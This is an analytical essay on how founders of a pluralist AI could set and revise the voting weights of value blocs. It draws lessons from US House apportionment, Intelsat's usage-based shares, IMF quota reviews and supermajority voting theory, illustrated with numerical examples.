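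The U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide for the fifteenth and subsequent decennial censuses* (1929) ended the deadlock by combining the ten-year count with a default. After each census, the President would send Congress a statement of every state's population and the number of seats it would receive under several methods of calculation. If Congress then passed no apportionment law, each state would get the seats calculated by the method Congress had last used.

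President Herbert Hoover released the first figures in November 1930, in *Statement on the 15th Decennial Census and Reapportionment*. Congress again failed to pass an apportionment law, but this time the number of seats per state changed anyway, and California's delegation grew from 11 to 20.

### Why the default matters more than the date

Suppose a scheduled review finds that five of A's seats should go to C. If the change needs a majority vote, A can stop it with its own 50 seats, however punctual the review was. If the reviewers' figures take effect unless a majority votes for something else, A needs at least one vote from another bloc. The date and the evidence are the same in both cases, but A can block the change alone only in the first. (The International Monetary Fund reviews its members' quotas on a regular schedule without a default of this kind, so a review can end with no change.)

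A could still look for a partner. The reviewers' figures would give A 45 seats, B 30 and C 25. A might propose 47, 33 and 20 instead, and B would gain three seats by agreeing. Two blocs can therefore still combine against a third when there is a default, but they have to agree on an alternative, which the House had failed to do for most of a decade.

Defaults also change who benefits from delay. In the 1920s, the eleven states kept their extra seats for as long as no law passed. Once the default was in place, members from states that stood to lose seats could gain nothing by delaying.

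However, the 1929 Act's default would lapse for a census if the President's statement did not reach Congress within the first week of the session. A president whose party stood to lose seats could in principle have restored the deadlock by missing the deadline. The founders of a pluralist AI could avoid this by having the AI apply the latest complete figures whenever somebody fails to report on time.

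To get the default, Congress also gave up the requirement in earlier laws that states draw compact, contiguous districts with roughly equal populations. The bill's sponsor, Edward Fenn, removed it, which gave members with friendly state legislatures a reason to support the bill. Napolio and Jenkins estimate that Republicans whose party controlled their state's legislature were 23 percentage points more likely to vote for the final bill than those whose opponents controlled it. Even so, members of both parties from states that stood to lose seats were 64 points less likely to vote for it than members from states that would gain them. Part of the fight over representation moved to redistricting within the states, where it continues.

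Founders could probably agree on a default with fewer concessions before anyone knows which blocs will shrink. Once a bloc expects to lose seats, it will want something in return for agreeing.

### Choosing the formula

Officials calculate each state's share of US House seats by putting the census figures into a formula, so the House doesn't need a review body to set the shares. This leaves officials no discretion that a bribe could influence, but the parties can still fight over which formula to use.

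The Congressional Research Service (2013), in *The U.S. House of Representatives Apportionment Formula in Theory and Practice*, compares two methods of turning exact shares into whole seats. The method of major fractions rounds a share up if it is at least halfway to the next whole number. The method of equal proportions, which the House now uses, rounds it up if it is at least the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers. Between one seat and two, the cutoff is √(1 × 2) ≈ 1.41 instead of 1.5. Both methods scale all the shares up or down slightly if the rounded numbers don't add up to the number of seats available.

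The difference is small but can be decisive. Suppose a fourth bloc, D, has 1.45% of the members:

| | Exact share | Major fractions | Equal proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.48 | 50 | 49 |
| B | 29.07 | 29 | 29 |
| C | 20.00 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 1.45 | 1 | 2 |

Under majority voting, A can block any proposal if it holds 50 seats but not if it holds 49, so A and D would both gain a lot from winning a technical argument about rounding.

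According to the Congressional Research Service, the major fractions method minimises the absolute differences between states' average district sizes, the equal proportions method minimises the proportional differences, and choosing between them is a matter of policy. Some critics say equal proportions favours small states. A bloc could therefore argue sincerely for the method that happens to help it.

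Congress faced such a choice in 1941, when the two methods differed on a single seat. Major fractions would have given it to Michigan and equal proportions to Arkansas. Arkansas reliably elected Democrats, and the Democratic majority in Congress adopted equal proportions.

Fixing one formula forever would prevent fights like this, but it would also preserve any mistake in it. Kromkowski and Kromkowski (1991) quote Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who said in 1929 that a permanent apportionment law should adapt "to the progressive state of knowledge". The delay rule would allow such changes. If A could change the rounding method only for the review after next, it would have to guess whether its share would then fall just above or just below the rounding cutoff.

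### Fighting over the inputs

A party that can't change the formula can try to change the numbers that go into it. The Census Bureau's (2026) proposal to leave out undocumented immigrants and some other non-citizens would keep the method of equal proportions but change the population numbers by changing who counts as a resident of each state. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census official, called the residence rules "a back door" in *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (Lotz, 2026).

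Relatively few seats may depend on the outcome. According to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026), the Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that excluding undocumented immigrants could move three of the 435 seats. California, Florida and Texas might each lose one, and Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio might each gain one. The estimate didn't cover excluding legal temporary immigrants.

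The fight over the Census Bureau's proposal to exclude unauthorised immigrants has still been large. The proposal received nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). A coalition of 24 attorneys general and two governors opposed it (Insider NJ's *AG Davenport Fights Trump Threats to Accurate 2030 Census* (2026)). Missouri had sued to have unauthorised immigrants excluded and dropped its case after the bureau published the proposal (Schneider's *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants* (2026)).

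Florida petitioned the bureau for a similar exclusion, although Pew's estimate suggests that the state could lose a seat as a result. Its officials may have had constitutional or partisan reasons that mattered more to them than the number of seats. The leaders of a bloc could also fight for rules that don't increase its weight, so founders can't always predict a dispute by working out who would gain seats.

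Even when the calendar is fixed, a delay of a few months can change who controls the inputs. Roll Call reports that Donald Trump tried to make a similar change to the 2020 figures near the end of his first term, but the pandemic delayed the calculation until after Joe Biden took office, and the new administration dropped the plan.

Formulas also make the payoff from cheating more predictable. B can't be sure that 1,000 false members will gain it anything when reviewers use their judgement, but under a membership formula it can calculate that they are worth about 0.7 of a seat. In the contest model, this is like raising r, which measures how decisive spending is, so a formula could increase spending on anything the parties can fake. Critch's rule for shifting weight towards the better predictor has the same weakness, because its inputs include the beliefs the parties report.

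Averaging the inputs over several years would help. If the formula used a ten-year average of membership, B would have to keep reporting its false members for all ten years to get the full benefit from them, and each year would give auditors another chance to find them. But a real change in membership would also take ten years to have its full effect.

### Intelsat's shares and bills

Another remedy is to use a formula input that is expensive to inflate. Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that ran a global network of communications satellites, based its members' shares on how much they used the network. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) and its companion operating agreement set out the rules.

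On 1 March each year, Intelsat reset each member's investment share to its percentage of all members' use over the previous six months, measured by charges. The share determined how much capital the member had to contribute. Its votes on the board of governors were based on the part of the share that came from international public services and certain long-distance domestic ones.

A member with a larger share therefore paid more. A member whose share rose also had to compensate those whose shares fell, based on the book value of Intelsat's assets minus its debts. If that value was $500 million, a member that went from 4% to 5% owed $5 million. A member that wanted extra votes had to pay for satellite capacity it didn't need and then buy a bigger stake in the satellites.

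The bill was a weaker deterrent than it looks, because most of the payment for the stake was an investment. Intelsat repaid capital over time and aimed to pay a return close to world interest rates, with an allowance for risk. The main cost of gaining votes was the charge for unnecessary use. Since only the six months before March counted, a member could also have increased its share by moving some traffic into those months. But no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally, so the largest user had little reason to inflate its use once it reached the cap.

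The founders of a pluralist AI could copy the basic idea by charging for seats. If a seat yields 1 unit a year and its holder pays 0.8 a year for it, ten seats are worth only 2 units a year after the charge. Three equal blocs would then spend 1.33 a year fighting over them instead of 6.67. The charge need not be wasted, since it could pay for running the AI.

But charging would favour rich blocs. A might barely notice the cost, while C might have to turn down seats it deserves on the evidence. Use of a satellite network was a reasonable measure of a member's stake in how it was run, but ability to pay is a poor measure of how much weight a moral view deserves. Animals and future generations can't pay at all.

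### Intelsat as a model for AI

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests that governments could borrow from Intelsat if they build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. It defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work as well as the most capable people. It focuses mainly on how Intelsat kept the United States in control at first while giving its allies some real influence.

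That history also includes a formula that was prone to dispute. Under the interim agreements of 1964, votes depended on estimated telephone traffic. The estimates counted international calls and domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, including American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. This increased the US share, which started at about 60%. Limits on new members' votes ensured it would never fall below 50.5%.

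In return, the other members got a promise to renegotiate. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreement, with its 40% cap, took effect in 1973. Forethought says the US had tried to keep the interim terms for as long as possible. Despite the promised review, those terms continued to favour the US until the members could agree on new ones.

Forethought leaves open what should determine votes in an AGI project. Its later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. Both works are about which governments would control a project, whereas the weights of a pluralist AI determine how much each value system counts in the AI's decisions. A formula based on use would be a bad way to set those weights, because a bloc could gain weight by having software agents send the AI requests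 day and night. This would be worthwhile whenever the bloc valued the extra weight more than the cost of the computing time.

### An emergency exception

Ten years is a long time to wait if someone discovers a false membership count or a new constituency appears. There will also be political pressure to act early. In 2025 Trump called for a new census in the middle of the decade, according to Roll Call. The founders would probably want an exception for emergencies, but if it were loosely worded, the parties could use it to trigger reweighting whenever they wanted.

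Intelsat's rules suggest how to admit newcomers safely. Between the annual calculations, its shares changed only after listed events, such as a member joining or leaving. The other members' shares then rose or fell in proportion, but votes were based only on the annual calculation. If the founders of a pluralist AI adjusted seats this way, admitting D with ten seats would leave A, B and C with 45, 27 and 18. They might disagree about whether to admit D, but A couldn't use D's admission to take seats from C.

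Errors are harder, because correcting one means taking seats from a particular bloc. Suppose a claim costs 5 units to bring, and eight years remain until the next scheduled review. A weak claim has a 20% chance of success and a sound one has a 90% chance. The table shows the average profit from each:

| What a successful claimant gets | Weak claim | Sound claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seats until the next review | +6.4 | +46.3 |
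| Five seats for two years | −3.1 | +3.6 |
| Five seats for two years, renewed automatically until the next review | +0.7 | +20.6 |

Without limits, claimants could use the exception to trigger reweighting between scheduled reviews. They would be most tempted just after a review, when a successful claimant would keep the seats for longest. Limiting a correction to five seats and two years makes weak claims not worth pursuing while still rewarding sound ones. Automatic renewal would undo the effect of the time limit, so a correction should expire unless the claimant proves its case again.

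The limits fail if a single seat is valuable enough. Under majority voting, A's 51st seat could be worth 10 units per decision, or 50 a year. Holding it for two years would be worth 95 units, so even a 20% chance of winning it would give A an average profit of 14 units. The founders could forbid emergency corrections that give a bloc a majority or take one away. But a bloc that deserved its 51st seat would then have to wait for the next scheduled review, possibly for most of a decade.

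## Supermajority triggers and the power to block

A calendar can fix when the blocs review the weights, but they may still have to vote on the result. Founders who worry that A and B will combine against C could require a supermajority, a share of the votes set above one half. That would make C's seats safer, but it would also protect any bloc that holds more seats than it deserves. A group large enough to prevent a supermajority, called a blocking minority, can use that power to keep its own seats or to demand something from the others in return for its consent.

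The threshold can apply to opening a review, to adopting new weights, or to both. If it takes 75 of the 100 votes to open a review, A or B can stop the reviewers from examining C's case for 25 seats. If the threshold applies only to adoption, the reviewers publish their findings first, and A has to vote openly against those findings. But a threshold for opening avoids wasting resources on reviews that have no chance of success, and it stops a single bloc from threatening its rivals with a review.

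At either stage, who can block depends on how the seats add up:

| Votes required | Who can block alone | Who can pass a change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 70 | A | A with either B or C |
| 71 to 80 | A, B | A with B |
| 81 to 100 | A, B, C | All three together |

Raising the requirement from 51 votes to 70 changes nothing, because A still needs one partner and can choose either B or C. Raising it to 71 gives B a veto.

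### Choosing a threshold

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule people would choose before they knew which side of future votes they would be on. Requiring a larger share of votes reduces the harm that other people's decisions may do to a voter, and unanimity eliminates it because anyone can veto a harmful decision. But a larger required share also means that reaching agreement takes more time and effort. The best rule minimizes the combined total of harm, time and effort, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no general reason why that rule should be simple majority.

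Let k be the required share of the votes, and suppose the two costs are 60(1 − k) and 40k². The total is 39.8 units at 51%, 37.5 at 75% and 40 at 100%, so 75% is best. If bad decisions could do twice as much harm, unanimity would be best. Because the three totals are close, founders who misjudged the costs slightly could easily pick the wrong threshold, but they wouldn't lose much by it.

Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested the second cost in a laboratory experiment published in 2013. Groups of three divided a sum of money that shrank each time they failed to agree. Those that needed unanimity took longer to agree than those that needed only two votes.

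The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1975 that unanimity lets one person impose the existing arrangement on everyone else. Buchanan and Tullock's first cost includes the harm done by decisions that pass but not the harm done by blocking a decision, as when A stops C from getting the 25 seats it deserves. Counting the harm from blocking lowers the best threshold, and this harm matters more when the founders have less trust in their original weights.

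### The 64% rule

Another argument for supermajorities is that simple majority voting may never settle on an outcome. When people vote on several issues at once, every possible outcome may lose to some other outcome.

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found conditions that prevent this in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988). They assume that each voter has an ideal outcome and prefers whatever is closer to it. They also assume that the voters' ideals are spread smoothly around a centre, with no separate clusters. (Formally, the density of ideals is concave.) If the outcome has n dimensions, the share of voters who prefer any given alternative to the average ideal is then at most

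1 − ((n + 1) / (n + 2))ⁿ⁺¹

That is 55.6% for one dimension, 57.8% for two and 59.0% for three, and it approaches 63.2% as the number of dimensions grows. So if a change needs 64% of the votes, no alternative can defeat the average ideal, however many issues are involved.

This result might apply to an AI that thousands of individuals govern directly. It doesn't apply to three organised blocs that each want more seats. Under a 64% rule, A could make a series of offers:

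| | In favour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| First vote | A and C | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Second vote | A and B | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Third vote | A and C | 65 | 15 | 20 |

Both blocs in favour gain five seats each time. After the third vote, C is back where it started and A can change the weights without anyone's help. B and C would do better to refuse every offer, but each has to trust the other to refuse as well.

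### Who may change the threshold

A threshold offers little protection if it is easy to change. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied this problem in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). In their model, people vote on whether to change the status quo, and the more often they expect to want change, the lower the threshold they prefer. Barberà and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule could win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it. They also consider constitutions with two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the voting rule.

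Founders could adopt a supermajority rule to protect C and still leave C unprotected. Suppose new weights need 81 votes, but a simple majority can change that requirement. A and B hold 80 votes between them, so they could lower the requirement to 75 and then divide C's seats. They could not do this if changing the requirement also took 81 votes, because they would be one vote short.

### What a blocker can charge

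A veto is valuable even to a bloc that doesn't object to a change. Suppose new weights would benefit A and B by 30 units each and leave C no better or worse off. If the change needs 75 votes, A and B can pass it without C and keep all 60 units. If it needs 81, they need C's consent. If the three blocs then split the gain equally, C gets 20 units for agreeing.

The parties may also fail to agree. If each bloc holds out for 25 units, the demands add up to 75 and the change fails, even though it would have left nobody worse off. Each bloc has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, as in a settlement over lobbying.

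The 75% threshold therefore changes which seat is most worth fighting over, from the one that gives a bloc a majority to the one that lets it block alone. With 75 of 100 votes required, a bloc needs 26 seats to block. C has 20, so six more would give it a veto as well as the ordinary influence of six seats. A and B would spend more to stop C from gaining its 26th seat than its 25th.

### A larger fight at the founding

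If blocs can usually stop the weights from changing, the first allocation may last almost forever. That makes it worth more. In the earlier example, ten seats yielded 10 units a year, the blocs valued each future year at 10% less than the one before, and three equal blocs together spent two-thirds of what the seats were worth. If reviews take place every ten years, the founding contest for those seats depends on how likely each review is to reopen the allocation:

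| Chance that a review reopens the seats | Value at the founding | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65 | 43 |
| 50% | 79 | 53 |
| 10% | 95 | 63 |
| 0% | 100 | 67 |

More patient blocs would fight much harder. If they valued each future year at only 2% less than the one before, ten seats would be worth 91 units if held for ten years and 500 if held forever, and making the seats permanent would raise spending at the founding from 61 to 333. A bloc whose values include concern for future generations might be even more patient.

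In this simple model, the founding fight uses no more resources than the later fights it replaces. But it would happen when the founders might not yet have an independent review body, audited membership figures or any record of how the AI behaves, and whatever the winner gained by deception would be very hard to take back. This makes it harder to achieve Yudkowsky's aim of giving people no motive to fight over an AI's starting point.

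### IMF quotas

Each member of the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, has a quota that sets its financial contribution and most of its voting power. The fund's founding treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, but changing them takes 85% of the votes. The United States has about 17% of the quotas, according to T20 Brasil, and a slightly smaller share of the votes, so no change can pass without its support.

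The fund's most important decisions used to require 80% of the votes. An amendment that took effect in 1978 raised the requirement to 85%, which let the United States keep its veto even as its share of the votes fell below 20%.

In December 2010, IMF governors with 95.32% of the votes approved a reform package, according to *After Lengthy Delay, Congress Approves IMF Governance Reforms* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* explains that the package would move about 6% of quotas and votes to emerging and developing countries. The quota increase needed consent from members with only 70% of the quotas, so the United States couldn't have stopped it alone. But the package tied the increase to an amendment on the IMF's executive board, which needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. US law required Congress to approve both,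 which it didn't do until December 2015.

Some American critics had objected to an exemption that let the IMF lend an unprecedented sum to Greece in 2010 despite clear signs that Greece couldn't repay its debts. The fund's board removed the exemption in January 2016, a month after Congress approved the reform. The removal looks partly like a concession in return for Congress's approval, although IMF staff had also proposed it.

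The delay also hurt the United States. While China was waiting for more votes at the IMF, it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and several European allies joined despite American opposition. China had other reasons to want its own bank. Still, a bloc that can't win the seats it thinks it deserves in a pluralist AI might leave and build a rival.

Later reviews have changed the shares even less. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Quota reform impasse likely as IMF faces legitimacy crisis* (2019), members had promised to finish the fifteenth review by January 2014. It ended in 2020 without an increase. Members then moved the deadline for the sixteenth from 2020 to December 2023. That review raised every member's quota by 50%, which left their shares unchanged. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) attributes the lack of change to "significant differences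 in views" about the quota formula and how to realign the shares. Governors with 92.86% of the votes approved the increase, a figure they could not have reached without the United States.

Even this increase had not taken effect by October 2026. The increase needs written consent from members with 85% of the quotas, according to the IMF's *16th General Review of Quotas* (2023), which lets the US Congress block what the US governor supported. The United States had not ratified it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). In May the fund's board extended the deadline for consent again, to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

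Ranck and Smith note in *BWC Backgrounder* that the Trump administration's budget request for 2026 asked Congress to approve the increase. They expect Congress to attach conditions, as it has before. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2026 that the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). If it does, the United States has little reason to approve the increase quickly.

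Realigning the shares has gone more slowly still. In 2023 the governors asked for possible approaches to realignment by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reports that members postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to a set of principles. The IMF (2026) published the resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles* in April. They call for shares that better reflect members' positions in the world economy, but contain no new formula. The seventeenth review was due by December 2025. In October 2026 China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, was still asking for a formula, a timetable and a meaningful change in shares, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. China has about 6% of the votes but about a sixth of the world economy.

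The reviews have continued, often late, but the last substantial shift in shares took effect in 2016. The American veto only partly explains this. The members of the European Union together hold about a quarter of the votes, so they could also block a realignment, and several of them would lose from one. A report that Boston University describes considers how to win the consent of countries whose quota shares would fall by compensating them.

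A larger IMF quota obliges a country to contribute more money, while a bloc in a pluralist AI would gain weight without any such obligation. Countries should therefore be less eager to gain IMF shares than blocs would be to gain weight. The long dispute over IMF shares is a more worrying precedent because it happened despite this obligation.

### When removing compromise takes compromise

Yudkowsky considered a similar problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He first proposed that his AI should need less agreement among people's idealised wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. This favours blocking, with good reason, because doing nothing is often safer than acting if the AI has misunderstood what people want.

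Yudkowsky then worried that the same caution would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. If every change requires compromise, so does changing that requirement, and those who benefit from the old rule can preserve it. He wanted people to compromise on ordinary rules but not on the rules for making rules. He suggested that the winners of a strong enough victory should be able to rewrite the starting procedure completely, but added that he was still working out these issues.

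Yudkowsky's solution is riskier for a pluralist AI with real blocs. His AI would measure agreement among people's idealised wishes, which nobody could fake by bargaining. In the running example, a "strong enough victory" could be A and B's 80 votes, which they could use to rewrite the rules and exclude C. Requiring 81 votes for any change would prevent this, but C could then preserve a bad rule for as long as it benefits, which is the flaw Yudkowsky feared.

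### Whether supermajorities protect minorities

Defenders of supermajority triggers usually reply that stability is worth some inertia because it protects minorities. A small religious community might refuse to join a pluralist AI if larger blocs could later vote its seats away. If it did join without a veto, it would have to keep spending money to defend those seats.

This argument supports unanimity better than it supports thresholds between simple majority and unanimity. At 75 votes, B has a veto but C doesn't, so C is worse off than under simple majority. Anthony McGann argued in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) that, under majority rule, a losing minority can generally offer one of the winners a better deal. If A and B agree to take C's seats under simple majority, C can offer to join A against B instead. When a change needs 75 votes, C has nothing to offer A, because together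 they have only 70.

Even a unanimity rule protects whatever the founders chose, including their mistakes. If C deserves 25 seats but has only 20, and A holds the other five, the rule that stops B from taking C's 20 seats also lets A keep those five.

Founders could protect small blocs more directly by guaranteeing each a minimum number of seats, as long as a bloc that split had to share one guarantee among its fragments. The *Diriyah Guiding Principles* similarly protect the quota shares of the IMF's poorest members. If C were sure of keeping at least 15 seats, it would have less need for a veto over everything else. But the guarantee would need a high threshold for repeal, or A and B could abolish it and then take the seats.

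### Reducing the cost of blocking

The founders could also keep a supermajority but limit how much a bloc gains by using its veto. Suppose a proposal would permanently take ten seats from B, each worth 1 unit a year, and the change needs 75 votes, so B can block it. With the same 10% discount, B would want at least the following compensation to consent:

| Rule | Compensation B would need |
|---|---|
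| 75 votes, with no other limit | 100 |
| Low threshold to open a review, 75 votes to adopt | 100 |
| At most five seats can move at one review | 50 |
| Threshold falls to 51 votes after five years | 41 |
| Change takes effect after ten years | 35 |

The bloc that receives the seats also gains less, or gains later, so these limits don't automatically make a deal easier. They mainly reduce how much both sides are willing to spend on the fight.

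#### A low threshold to open and a high one to adopt

If 20 votes were enough to open a review, C could always get a hearing. The evidence might persuade some of A's members, and A would have to explain why it was ignoring the findings. But the IMF's experience suggests that publicity alone may not change the weights, since its members have agreed for years that realignment is urgent.

A low threshold for opening also brings back some of the danger of frivolous claims, though the high threshold for adoption reduces it. Earlier, A could profitably spend 5 units on a 20% chance of winning seats worth 50. If the need for 75 votes cut that chance to 5%, the attempt would be worth only 2.5 units on average, and A wouldn't bother. B could ignore threats against its own seats because it could veto the result. C has no veto, since A and B together have 80 votes, so any remaining threats would most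 likely be aimed at C.

#### Limits on each review

The *Diriyah Guiding Principles* also say that reviews should avoid "excessive change" in any member's share, up or down. A pluralist AI could have an exact limit, such as five seats per review. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, the limit reduces the harm a bad vote can do, which makes a lower threshold safer. In the earlier illustration, if the limit reduced the harm from 60(1 − k) to 40(1 − k), the best threshold would fall from 75% to 50%. A limit could therefore replace part of the supermajority requirement.

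The drawback is that correction is slow. If a bloc has 20 seats too many and reviews take place every ten years, the last five will move 30 years after the first. A small change can also have a large effect when a bloc is close to the blocking threshold. If B lost five seats to C, A and C would have 75 votes between them, and B would lose its veto. The founders could require separate approval for any change that gives a bloc a veto or takes one away, but the blocs would then fight hardest over that approval.

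#### A threshold that falls over time

A falling threshold lets a minority delay a change but not stop it forever. A proposal might need 75 votes at first, and 51 if it is still pending after five years. B could meanwhile publish objections or negotiate better terms. After the five years, A and C could pass the change with their 70 votes.

The danger is that A and C would wait. In 1996 Pope John Paul II changed the rules for papal elections to let the cardinals replace the two-thirds requirement with a simple majority after about 30 failed ballots. Critics pointed out that a majority could then refuse to compromise and wait for the lower threshold. Pope Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule in 2007.

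Waiting is less attractive when it does more harm, and C loses far more from five years without the seats than the cardinals lose from a few days of voting. The founders could also reserve the lower threshold for changes that the review body had recommended. A and C could then outwait B's veto only if the evidence supported them, though they would have another reason to try to capture the reviewers.

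#### Changes that take effect later

Delay can also weaken a bloc's reasons for blocking. If B lost ten seats only after ten years, its present leaders might have retired by then, and its members might want something different from the AI. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution similarly delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate rise.

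Delay keeps weights that the blocs already know to be wrong in place for ten more years. It also does little to soften opposition from a bloc that cares about the distant future as much as the present, since that bloc loses almost as much either way. And B would have ten years to get the change repealed. B would still hold its 30 seats during that time, so it could repeal the change with A's help even if repeal required 75 votes. If the seats were due to go to C, C could block the repeal only if repeal required at least 81 votes.

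#### When one bloc holds half the seats

None of these limits removes A's veto. A has 50 seats, so it can block a correction at any threshold above 50 votes, even if the threshold has fallen to a simple majority. The founders could have the reviewers' figures take effect by default, as in the US apportionment law of 1929. A would then need a partner to stop them.

The founders could also bar a bloc from voting on cuts to its own seats. B and C could then pass any cut to A, so the founders would need a strict limit on how many seats could move at once. Or they could count each bloc as one vote, which would let B and C outvote A by two to one. But A would then have a reason to split into three blocs.
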